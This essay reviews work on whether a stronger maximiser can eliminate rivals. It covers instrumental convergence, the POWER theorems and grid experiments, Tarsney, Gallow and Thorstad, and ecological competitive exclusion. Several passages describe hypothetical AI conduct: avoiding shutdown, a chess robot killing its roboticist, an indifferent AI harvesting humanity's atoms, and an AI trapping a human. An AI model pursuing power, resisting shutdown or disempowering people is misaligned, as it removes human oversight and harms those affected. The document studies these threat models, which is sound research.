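# Competition between maximisers: can a stronger rival eliminate an agent whatever its utility function?

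## What does it mean for one maximiser to eliminate another?

Maximisers compete when two or more agents, each trying to get as much as it can of whatever it values, need the same limited resources. Ecologists and economists have long studied similar competition between species that share a food supply and between firms that share a market. In the 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists began to ask whether an advanced artificial intelligence far more capable than the agents around it would leave them in existence, and whether that would depend on its goals or theirs.

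### Goals, strength and shared needs

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. A maximiser is an agent that picks the actions with the highest expected score, which is the average score across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For example, a machine whose score is the number of paperclips in existence might have to choose between making 100 paperclips for certain and using a riskier process that yields 300 half the time and none the other half. The riskier process raises its expected score by 150, so the machine chooses it. A machine that counts thumbtacks would make the same choice if it had the same options for making thumbtacks.

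The definition of a maximiser does not restrict what an agent may want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats expected-utility maximisation as an assumption about how an agent gets from ends to means, compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. People, firms and current AI systems fit this assumption only roughly, and Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that optimisation weeds out every agent that does not maximise expected utility.

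An agent's intelligence does not determine its goals either, if the orthogonality thesis is right. Bostrom (2012), who named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, claimed that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. In that sense, a superbly intelligent machine could have the sole purpose of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is possible, not what is likely or easy to build. But if it is right, we cannot infer that a rival will value other agents just because it is intelligent.

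Strength here means an agent's ability to gain and hold resources against opposition, whatever it wants them for. Intelligence, factories, weapons, allies and a head start all add to it. The definition excludes goals because including ruthlessness, for example, would settle by definition whether goals matter in a contest.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser and the thumbtack maximiser share a world. Neither cares about the other's product, but both need metal and energy, and steel made into paperclips cannot also be made into thumbtacks. Agents with different final goals tend to want the same means. This tendency is called instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless something counteracted them. Bostrom restated the idea as the thesis that some means, including survival, better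 technology and more resources, improve the odds of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Agents can compete for these means without enmity. The essay *Lower stakes alignment scenario* includes a drawing of a paperclip maximiser punching a staple maximiser, whose caption describes the two as "just in each other's way".

### Destruction, displacement and absorption

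An agent is eliminated when it loses all influence over what happens. Influence is a better criterion than the survival of particular hardware, because a software agent can move to another computer or run as several copies. Bostrom suggests that it may make more sense to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their hardware. A thumbtack maximiser that loses a data centre has only had a setback if it carries on from a copy, but it is eliminated if its goal no longer affects anything, even if the machines it ran on still work.

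The plainest way for one maximiser to eliminate another is to destroy it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) describes a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. It can't win any more games if someone unplugs it. If it expects its roboticist to keep trying to do so, it gains by killing the roboticist, and its utility function, which covers only chess, doesn't penalise murder.

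A rival can displace an agent without attacking it, by taking the resources the agent needs to keep going. Bostrom mentions an agent that starts late and finds that others have already secured every resource within reach. A thumbtack maximiser would be in that position if it were switched on a year after a paperclip maximiser had bought every mine and power station, even if nobody noticed it. It would still have whatever it started with, but its machines would wear out, and without metal and energy to replace them it would gradually lose all its influence.

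In absorption, the agent's assets survive but serve another agent's goal. The paperclip maximiser might seize its rival's computers and factories and rewrite the software so that they all work towards making paperclips. Other mergers preserve part of the weaker agent's goal. LessWrong's *Value handshakes* quotes a scenario by the essayist Scott Alexander in which a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser, spreading from different galaxies, meet and agree that the odds in a war would be 60 to 40. Instead of fighting, both rewrite themselves into a single successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in those proportions. The thumbtack maximiser ceases to exist as a separate agent, but its goal keeps a 40 per cent weight in what the successor does, so on the definition above it has escaped elimination. Omohundro similarly expects that defeated military systems would rather have their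 utility functions changed in ways that preserve some of their original goals than be completely destroyed. Absorption becomes elimination as the loser's weight in the successor's goals shrinks to zero.

### Three claims in one question

The statement that a stronger rival can eliminate an agent whatever its utility function may mean any of three things. The no-protection claim is that no utility function, however modest or fierce, protects an agent from a sufficiently stronger rival. The motive claim is that almost any agent, whatever it ultimately wants, has a reason to take others' resources. The selection claim is that competition over time decides which utility functions remain in a population.

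Each can hold without the others. A much stronger agent that cares about its weaker neighbours could eliminate them but never will. Two greedy agents of equal strength both have the motive, but neither has an advantage. Selection can also happen without a hostile act. Suppose two agents start with equal holdings and never meet. One grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other spends more on what it enjoys and grows by 1 per cent. After a century, the slower agent's utility function determines how about 12 per cent of the total is used.

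Although the no-protection claim sounds the boldest, it has the least content. How much it has depends on what "sufficiently stronger" means. If it means both able and determined to eliminate the agent, the claim is only that a rival able and determined to eliminate an agent will do so. Nothing could count against this, because any rival that failed would not qualify as sufficiently stronger. If it means only able, the claim has some content but also some counterexamples. A thumbtack maximiser that meets a much stronger thumbtack maximiser may well be protected by its utility function, because it already does what the stronger one wants done.

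The matter worth investigating, then, is when a rival has both the means and the motive.

A stronger agent does not necessarily have the means to eliminate a weaker one, since the weaker one can increase the resources needed to win. A text on Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro's website, describes agents that make their own structure so complex that competitors must waste resources to sense and model them. Posing a hard problem appears to take fewer resources than solving one, and this asymmetry might let "some range of weaker entities" coexist with stronger ones. The range is vague, however, and the asymmetry rests on an unproven conjecture in computer science, that P does not equal NP.

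Bostrom gives two reasons for removing a neighbour: it is made of, or holds, usable resources, and it may be a threat. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* applies both to humanity. An indifferent AI can harvest the sun's energy and also the far smaller store in living things, which is worth taking if it yields more energy than harvesting it uses. Humans may also be a threat, because people who have just built one superintelligence might build another.

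Even when an attack would gain more resources than it uses up, trading may gain more still. In the model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), agents trade and cooperate only as long as this brings them more than seizing the resources would. If the thumbtack maximiser holds 100 tonnes of steel, and an attack certain to succeed would use up the equivalent of 30 tonnes, the paperclip maximiser would net 70 tonnes by attacking. It would therefore trade if trading with a surviving thumbtack maximiser would bring in 80 tonnes, and attack if trading would bring in only 60. The thumbtack maximiser's preference for thumbtacks matters here only if it affects what that maximiser has to offer or how hard it fights.

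An agent can also have a reason to take resources without deciding to take them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to merge: that certain means would help with most goals, that agents will pursue those means, and that they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This objection has force for agents with several goals, but a machine that values only paperclips has no other value to weigh against the gain. However, a maximiser can have more than one goal. Its utility function can give weight to a neighbour's survival, and how many actual agents have such a utility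 function is an empirical question.

### Three environments

An agent's means and motive for eliminating a rival both depend on which other agents exist. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish three environments in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with mental abilities as broad as a human being's, might find itself. They use the division to ask when such a machine would rewrite its goals, but it serves equally well for asking who can eliminate whom. Millidge drew a coarser distinction in December 2025, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, between "AI monotheism", in which one AI becomes vastly more intelligent than everything else, and "AI polytheism", in which many AIs compete. Miller and colleagues include a case between these two.

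A dominant agent, by far the most powerful in its environment, does not have to worry about how others treat it. The no-protection claim matters most in this case, because the dominant agent clearly meets the condition of being sufficiently stronger. Miller and colleagues ask the reader to imagine pleading with a paperclip maximiser that is about to turn the reader's atoms into paperclips. The maximiser reasons extremely well, so the reader could point out a mathematical error if it were making one. Otherwise, the only argument that could work is that sparing the reader will lead to more paperclips in the end. The victim's wishes carry no weight of their own, and its fate depends on what the dominant agent's utility function contains. Instrumental convergence also supports firmer predictions in this case. Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is more informative about agents with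 a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. For other agents, an observer often cannot say which option brings more power without first knowing what the agent wants.

The motive claim matters most among a few powerful agents, each strong enough that the others have to care how it treats them. Each may want what the others hold, but this justifies an attack only if the likely gains outweigh the losses. In Alexander's galactic scenario, as quoted on LessWrong, an attacker might lose outright, would have to spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips, might win but be left weak enough for a third party to defeat, and might face scorched-earth measures from a losing superintelligence. An argument about a lone powerful agent therefore does not automatically apply to one with peers, and Bostrom himself conceded that the possible presence of other superintelligences complicates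 the usual instrumental reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

In the last environment, many nearly equal agents live at the edge of survival, and one that does slightly worse than its peers probably does not last. A small handicap is enough to eliminate an agent, even if no rival has a commanding lead or plans to eliminate it. One such handicap is making paperclips with resources that a neighbour would use to acquire more resources. The selection claim matters most under these conditions, and Miller and colleagues predict that such agents would abandon almost all of their original utility functions for ones that favour survival. This prediction depends on the competition staying unrestrained. Agents that managed to agree on limits could keep more of their original goals.

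An agent can move from one environment to another, as the paperclip maximiser does in the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper. It starts out weak and has to care what its programmers think of it, because they can turn it off. Later it reaches superhuman intelligence and can impose its will on humanity. It spreads to nearby galaxies and meets a few other intelligent agents from alien civilisations, which form coalitions and go to war over resources. Eventually it encounters thousands of peers, and the competition pushes all of them, including the paperclip maximiser, to the edge of survival.

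## Why would agents with unrelated goals compete at all?

A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser have unrelated goals, but both have a reason to seek metal and energy, because these are useful for either goal. Omohundro and Bostrom reached this conclusion, known as instrumental convergence, by asking what would help a single agent, whatever its goal.

Two agents do not necessarily compete. They can both use the same mathematical proof, though only one can use a given tonne of steel. Tarsney describes a case in which even absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is not scarce. A group of friends ordering pizza all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, but only because the others defer. When agents want different things and will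 not defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power will also seek to disempower others. Part of the answer is resource overlap, the degree to which two competitors depend on the same resources.

### Measuring how useful a position is

To test any of this, researchers need a number for how useful a position would be to an agent whose goal they don't know. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed one in 2021, called POWER, which Thorstad sets out in a simplified form. The agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function lists how much each state pays, and it plays the part of the utility function. The agent also has a discount factor, γ, which is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. An agent with a γ of 0.99 is patient, while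 one with a γ of 0.1 cares about little beyond its next move. For a given reward function R, let V(s) be the largest discounted total that the agent can collect starting from state s. Then:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over all the reward functions the agent might have

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent already occupies, because power concerns only what the agent can still bring about. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step, which keeps the number finite for very patient agents.

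Suppose every state gives a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If it can choose which of two states to stay in forever, its POWER is 2/3, because it will choose the better one. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4.

Turner and colleagues proved that options tend to bring POWER. Suppose that, after some relabelling of states, everything an agent could do from state B matches something it could do from state A. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles give A more POWER than B as the reverse. They also proved that, under certain conditions, moving towards the region with more options is the best choice at least as often as moving towards the region with fewer. Shutdown, which they model as a state with no exit, offers hardly any options, so an agent usually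 does better by avoiding it. From this they conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them. But the theorems concern an agent acting alone, so the claim about other agents is an extrapolation.

### Two agents on a grid

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) reports computer experiments that began with a single agent and later added a second to the model. On a three-by-three grid, the single agent's POWER was highest in the centre, where no cell is more than two steps away, and lowest in the corners. In a larger maze, a short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at every junction, while a patient agent's POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle.

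Harris took this as a hint that patient agents might compete, because several of them would want the same few cells. In a comment, he imagined a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that would each start by converting the Earth into computing hardware, which is useful for either goal. They would act differently only later, when they started to use the power they had accumulated.

In the experiments with two agents, one stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. For each of many reward functions, the program first finds the human's best policy, a rule for which move to make in each state, while the AI moves at random. It then freezes this policy and finds the AI's best policy against it. Harris and simonsdsuo justify this order by assuming that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to stand still. If both agents could adapt, the definition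 of POWER would also have to refer to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither agent can improve on alone, and a game can have several of these. With the human frozen, each agent's POWER in a given state is the average future reward it earns when the human's frozen policy plays against the AI's optimised one.

On the small grid, each agent can occupy any of nine cells, so there are 81 joint states. The experimenters calculated both agents' POWER in every joint state and then the correlation between the two. The correlation is positive if states that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other, and negative if they tend to be bad.

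When the two agents had identical reward functions, the correlation was exactly 1 because they always received the same reward at the same time. The human even had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and the human in a corner (0.9206) than when they swapped places (0.9139), because the AI made better use of its freedom to benefit them both.

When the reward functions were independent, the correlation fell to about −0.5, so the human tended to have less POWER when the AI had more options. The AI's own POWER hardly depended on the human's position, apparently because the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly. The experimenters call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

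The experimenters also tried partly similar goals, by giving both agents the same rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. In this small world, the correlation of POWER stayed negative until the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2, so slightly similar goals were not enough to stop the agents' interests in positions from conflicting. The figure of 0.2 depends strongly on how the experimenters mixed the rewards, and it is not an estimate for any real pair of agents. A correlation between goals can also mislead, because an AI and a human may agree about most states while the AI's favourite state, which it will head for, is the human's worst.

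On this grid, the agents could stand in the same cell and pass through each other. They affected each other only because each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, so whenever the AI moved, the rewards in the cells around the human changed. If each agent had cared only about its own cell, the AI's position would have made no difference to the human and the correlation would have been zero. Agents with unrelated goals therefore compete only if they care about something that both can change, as the paperclip and thumbtack maximisers do when they need the same steel.

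The final experiments used a maze of 31 cells, or 961 joint states, and kept the goals independent. Harris and simonsdsuo then added a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell, so one could block the other's way. The correlations between the agents' POWER were as follows:

| | Agents could share a cell | Agents could not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
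| Patient agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made short-sighted agents less opposed because each lost options when the other was right next to it, so both did better by keeping apart. Before the rule, for example, the human had more POWER with the AI beside it in a corridor (0.680) than with the AI at a junction (0.653), where the AI had more options. Under the rule, the AI could block the corridor, and the human had less POWER with the AI there (0.640) than with the AI at the junction (0.651).

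Agents became more opposed as they became more patient. The AI had its highest POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps away from being able to block the exit. Signs of this appeared abruptly when the discount factor rose somewhere above 0.9. To block the exit, the AI would have had to stay at the mouth of the corridor, which would have limited its own freedom. Harris notes that the AI preferred to keep its own options in this case, but still valued being able to trap the human.

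This is the closest the experiments come to displacement, and it is still far from elimination. No agent in the maze can die or run out of resources. Even when the AI could block its way, the human's POWER in the two positions above was 0.640 and 0.651, compared with an average of 0.5 for an agent moving at random. The correlation also counts every joint state equally, including states the agents might never reach.

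Freezing the human's policy makes the contest more one-sided than many real ones, because a rival that could learn might defend itself or offer a bargain. The set-up also gives the AI complete information about the human's policy, and uncertainty could make competition worse. Two agents that want to build the same house might each hoard materials because neither can be sure that the other will build it properly. The experimenters describe their findings as existence proofs based on examples, not yet backed by systematic study.

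### Would an agent with a random goal seek power?

The grid experiments draw rewards in one particular way, whereas Tarsney assumes almost nothing about an agent's goals. His agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and an agent has more power, in his sense, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He treats the agent's utility function as random, assuming that no outcome is favoured in advance, every utility function is possible, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

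Tarsney grades convergence by how likely such an agent is to choose more power over less. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less, strict if it is more likely to choose more than less, and absolute if it chooses more with probability 1.

Suppose one option lets an agent bring about every lottery that another option allows, plus some extra ones. Tarsney proves that convergence on this kind of power is strict, meaning that the agent never does worse with the wider range and does better under some utility functions. If the wider range extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent can do better whatever it wants. Convergence is then absolute, and the agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the extra power. Money, energy and computing hardware come close to giving an agent this kind of power, though Tarsney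 admits that the comparison involves quite a bit of idealisation.

Real choices seldom fit this pattern, because most open some possibilities and close others. We can still compare some of them by size. For instance, a choice between three flavours of ice cream is wider than a choice between two cakes, even though it includes no cake. For such comparisons, Tarsney proves only weak convergence in general. The convergence is strict if the narrower range, once we relabel its outcomes, fits inside the wider one with room to spare on every side.

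Some options also can't be ranked without knowing more about the agent's preferences. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave each of the rest at 1/6. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other three equally will prefer the first option, while an agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the others will prefer the second. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no ranking of all possible options by power can be even weakly convergent.

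In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also samples goals at random but finds less convergence. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful for an agent to have from what the agent would pursue. For example, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat that goal by stopping to gather resources.

For the general case, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes we have no reason to expect her to like any possible world more than any other. If she has a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. If she has three or more acts to choose from, and Gallow makes somewhat stronger assumptions about her desires, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In sequences of choices, she tends to favour options that allow her more choices later, and in many cases she tends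 to preserve her current desires. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, better technology or more resources.

Gallow gives an example in which an agent may risk death to have more choices later. Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow also doubts that eliminating humanity would give her more choices, since other agents who deliberate tend to force decisions on her.

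Gallow and Tarsney disagree largely because they randomise different things. In Tarsney's model, the utility function ranks final outcomes, which need not include the route that led to them. Gallow thinks Sia's desires should cover the route as well. If she wanted to calculate the digits of pi, for instance, she might prefer to keep calculating rather than pause to repurpose humanity's atoms. If every outcome includes the route, no option's range of lotteries can contain another's, and Tarsney's strongest results no longer apply. His model suits a paperclip maximiser, which doesn't care how paperclips come into existence, but it suits an agent with preferences about methods less well.

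Gallow points out that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is trivially useful, but so are birthday candles that require no sacrifice. Tarsney grants that his results are elementary but thinks they are still interesting, because they imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power. He also accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence. But if we know nothing about an agent's goals, he thinks, we have no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction, so the agent might still be more likely than not to choose power. This is plausible when such attitudes are weak. If they are strong, they outweigh the advantage of having more power, and the probability moves back towards the one-half that Gallow finds for a single choice between two acts.

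Other philosophers question different steps. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, a tendency Gallow accepts. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, holds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

### From valuing resources to taking them

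An agent with more POWER is in a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales will seek POWER just as one that wants paperclips will. But Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems establish little about an agent's other values. Even if almost every agent would benefit from having more steel, a stronger agent may leave its neighbour's steel alone because of what else it values. The theorems bear most directly on shutdown, and Thorstad finds little argument for the further step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at the expense of others.

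He also objects to drawing conclusions from the number of states an agent can reach. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, and can only do something like count sheep there. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem about preserving options implies that agents will tend to enter it, so designers could easily contain dangerous agents. We might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them accordingly. But then the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would choose, and we can no longer infer much from shutdown being only one state. The same doubt applies to the grid experiments, in which every joint state has its own independent reward.

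We also can't learn how likely an agent is to have a harmful goal by counting the harmful goals it might have had. Thorstad gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. If we swapped the numbers, he would be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways of shuffling the numbers that would make him a criminal, but it does little to raise the chance that he would have become one. He expects training to shape the values of advanced AI systems in a similar way. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act with real resources at stake. Still, those who predict theft need to explain why the agent would have goals that favour it.

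An agent may also give its neighbour's interests some weight, but too little. Thorstad describes two kinds of misaligned goals that might lead an AI to disempower humanity. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to the harm it would do. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. The attack described earlier would net the paperclip maximiser 70 tonnes of steel, enough for 70 million one-gram paperclips. If the maximiser also valued its neighbour's survival as much as 100 million paperclips, it would leave the neighbour alone. But if the neighbour accumulated so much steel that an attack would net 7,000 tonnes, enough for 7 billion paperclips, the maximiser would attack even though its utility function hadn't changed.

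## When does a slightly stronger competitor drive out a weaker one?

The agents in the grid experiments could get in each other's way, but they could not run out of anything they needed. Living things can run out of what they need, and ecologists have studied for about a century how species compete for the same limited resource. Often one species displaces the other without any motive to do so, and a very small advantage can be enough.

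### Complete competitors

Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, states that "complete competitors cannot coexist." Complete competitors are two populations that do not interbreed, live in the same place and occupy the same niche, making their living in exactly the same way. If one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other completely. Ecologists usually assume that one will multiply faster, on the grounds that no two species multiply at exactly the same rate.

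Hardin illustrates the principle with an imaginary savings bank that has only two depositors. The bank pays one 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, it confiscates one million from them in proportion to their balances. This doesn't change the ratio between the accounts, but the difference in interest does, so the depositor with the higher rate eventually owns everything. If the two start with equal savings and the bank pays interest once a year, the other depositor's share falls to 1 per cent after about 47,000 years, and he is down to his last cent after about 190,000 years. If the bank paid the same interest every hour, he would be down to his last cent in about 22 years.

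The classic experiments, which Gause described in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), came before Hardin's article. Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled animals that live in water and eat bacteria. He put 20 individuals of the larger species, *P. caudatum*, and 20 of the smaller *P. aurelia* in the same small tube of salt solution with a measured dose of bacteria. Other tubes held only one of the species. Every day he removed a tenth of the contents to count the animals, spun the tube in a centrifuge so that the rest sank, and replaced the old liquid with fresh, which returned the food supply to the same level.

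Because *P. aurelia* has only about two-fifths of the volume of *P. caudatum*, Gause compared the total volume of each species instead of the number of individuals. In his most carefully controlled series, *P. aurelia* growing alone levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64, so each unit of *P. caudatum* needed about 1.64 times as much food. In the mixed tubes, both species grew at first. By the fifth day there were about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Those 25 ate as much as 41 units of *P. aurelia* would have, so the total was equivalent to 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly what the food could support. From then on, one species could grow only if the other shrank, and *P. aurelia* eventually replaced *P. caudatum* entirely.

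Gause attributed this second stage to his sampling. Each sample removed a tenth of each species, which freed some food. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, with a maximum growth rate of 1.12 a day against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*, so it replaced its losses and also took some of the food that had supported its competitor. This small shift recurred daily until no *P. caudatum* remained.

The smaller species, *P. aurelia*, won only under these conditions, in which bacteria in the tubes gave off waste products that held *P. caudatum* back. Without those products, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better, so the outcome depended on whether speed or tolerance mattered more. Gause had seen a sharper reversal in earlier, less controlled experiments with a third animal, *Stylonychia*. In one medium, each *Stylonychia* took up as much room as 5.5 *Paramecium*. In a richer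 medium with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* strongly suppressed *Stylonychia*, which had almost no effect on *Paramecium*. We therefore can't call one species stronger than another without specifying the environment.

### How much overlap can a weaker competitor survive?

Few competitors are complete competitors. To deal with partial overlap, ecologists use a pair of equations that go back to the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra:

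dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

The left-hand side of each equation is how fast a population grows. N is the population's current size, r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is its carrying capacity, the size at which it would level off if it were alone. The competition coefficient α₂₁ measures how much room one individual of species 1 takes from species 2, compared with the room one individual of species 2 takes from its own kind. It is 1 if a competitor takes as much room as another member of the same species, and 0 if it takes none.

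When species 1 is alone at its carrying capacity, a few newly introduced individuals of species 2 can increase only if K₂ is greater than α₂₁K₁. Otherwise, species 1 already fills all the room they could use. Likewise, a few individuals of species 1 can increase among species 2 only if K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂. If both conditions hold, each species recovers whenever it becomes rare, and the two coexist. If only one species can increase from small numbers, it drives out the other. If neither can, the species that starts with a large enough advantage in numbers drives out the other.

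Suppose the stronger species has a carrying capacity of 100, the weaker one has a capacity of 95, and the two coefficients are equal. The populations then settle at these sizes:

| Competition coefficient | Stronger species | Weaker species |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 66.7 | 41.7 |
| 0.9 | 76.3 | 26.3 |
| 0.94 | 91.9 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

The weaker species survives only if the coefficient is below 0.95, which is its capacity divided by its competitor's. At a coefficient of 0.8 it keeps well over a third of the combined population, but at full overlap a 5 per cent disadvantage is fatal. (Above about 1.05, each species harms the other so much more than itself that the starting numbers decide which one survives.)

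The limit falls as the competitor gets stronger. A species needs a coefficient below 0.1 to survive against a competitor with ten times its capacity, and below 0.001 against one with a thousand times. A slightly stronger competitor therefore eliminates only a near-copy of itself, while a vastly stronger one can eliminate a species that has very little in common with it.

None of these conditions includes the growth rate, r, which in these equations affects how fast the populations change but not which of them can recover from small numbers. Growth rates do matter when there are regular losses, as there were in Gause's tubes. If we base the coefficients only on how much food each species ate, 64 units of *P. caudatum* were equivalent to 105 units of *P. aurelia*, so neither had an advantage once the food was fully used. *P. aurelia* gained the advantage because it recovered faster after each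 day's losses.

### Living on less

Ecologists usually have to put two species together to measure their competition coefficients, so the coefficients are better for describing a contest than for predicting its outcome. The ecologist David Tilman proposed a rule that only requires measuring each species by itself. As a population grows, it uses up its limiting resource, the one whose shortage holds it back, until births only just make up for deaths. Tilman called the resource level at that point R*. If several species depend on the same limiting resource, the one with the lowest R* should win, because it can keep growing after the resource has fallen too low for the others.

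In a common version of the model, a population's growth rate rises with the amount of the resource, at first steeply and then more slowly, towards a maximum. R* then depends on three numbers:

R* = D × H / (μ − D)

Here μ is the maximum growth rate, D is the rate at which individuals die or wash away, and H is the amount of the resource at which the population grows at half its maximum rate. A high maximum growth rate lowers R*, but so do low losses and the ability to grow well when the resource is scarce.

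*Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* (1981) reports a test with two diatoms, single-celled algae that need silicate for their glassy shells. At 13°C, *Asterionella* had a maximum growth rate of about 0.8 a day and reached half of it at 2.1 micromoles of silicate per litre. For *Synedra*, the figures were 0.75 and about 5. If both lose a fifth of their population a day, and we ignore a minimum threshold in the fitted model, *Asterionella* would have an R* of about 0.7 and *Synedra* about 1.8, so *Asterionella* should win. At 24°C, *Asterionella*'s maximum growth rate fell to 0.66, and it needed 10 micromoles to reach half of that. Its R* would rise to about 4.3 while *Synedra*'s would stay the same, so *Synedra* should win.

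The experimenters grew the two diatoms together at temperatures from 8° to 24°C. As expected from measurements on each species, *Asterionella* displaced *Synedra* below 20°C and *Synedra* displaced *Asterionella* above it. At 20°C, the two species' measured needs did not differ significantly, yet *Synedra* won from every starting point. A difference too small for the experimenters to detect may have decided the outcome.

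Huisman, Jonker and colleagues (1999), in *Competition for Light Between Phytoplankton Species*, applied the same idea to light. Phytoplankton, microscopic organisms that live by photosynthesis in open water, compete by shading one another. Each species has a critical light intensity, which corresponds to R*. Its population shrinks when the light that gets through the water falls below this intensity. The researchers grew each of four species alone, under a lamp with an intensity of 60 micromoles of photons per square metre per second. They estimated each species' critical intensity both by measuring the light that got through once the population had stopped growing and by fitting a mathematical model to the whole course of its growth. Then they grew the species together.

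| Species | Critical intensity, fitted | Critical intensity, measured | Species it displaced in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chlorella* | 1.80 | 2.75 | All three others |
| *Microcystis* | 2.30 | 2.85 | *Aphanizomenon*, *Scenedesmus* |
| *Aphanizomenon* | 2.64 | 2.44 | *Scenedesmus* |
| *Scenedesmus* | 5.71 | 6.49 | None |

The fitted values predicted every winner. Neither larger size nor an early lead was an advantage in these experiments. *Chlorella* beat *Scenedesmus*, although its cells are only two or three thousandths of a millimetre across and *Scenedesmus* forms colonies about 20 thousandths of a millimetre long. *Aphanizomenon* grew faster than *Microcystis* and built up a dense population, then gradually lost to it. A few *Chlorella* cells could take over an established culture of *Scenedesmus*, but *Scenedesmus* could not invade *Chlorella*. On day 67 of one experiment, *Chlorella*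 accidentally got into a vessel of *Scenedesmus* and began to spread there too.

*Aphanizomenon* should have come first according to the measured values, but it lost to two of its three competitors. Huisman and colleagues suggest that the fitted values may be more informative because they draw on the whole growth curve, but they acknowledge that the match might be a coincidence. The evidence is clearest for *Scenedesmus*, which came last on both measures and lost every contest.

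### Why so many species survive

Outside the laboratory, exclusion seems to be much less common than these experiments suggest. A lake or a stretch of ocean may contain many species of phytoplankton in well-mixed water that all need light and much the same few nutrients. Nutrients are often scarce in summer, so competition should be severe, and the species with the lowest requirements should have displaced most of the others long ago. Ecologists call the coexistence of so many species the paradox of the plankton.

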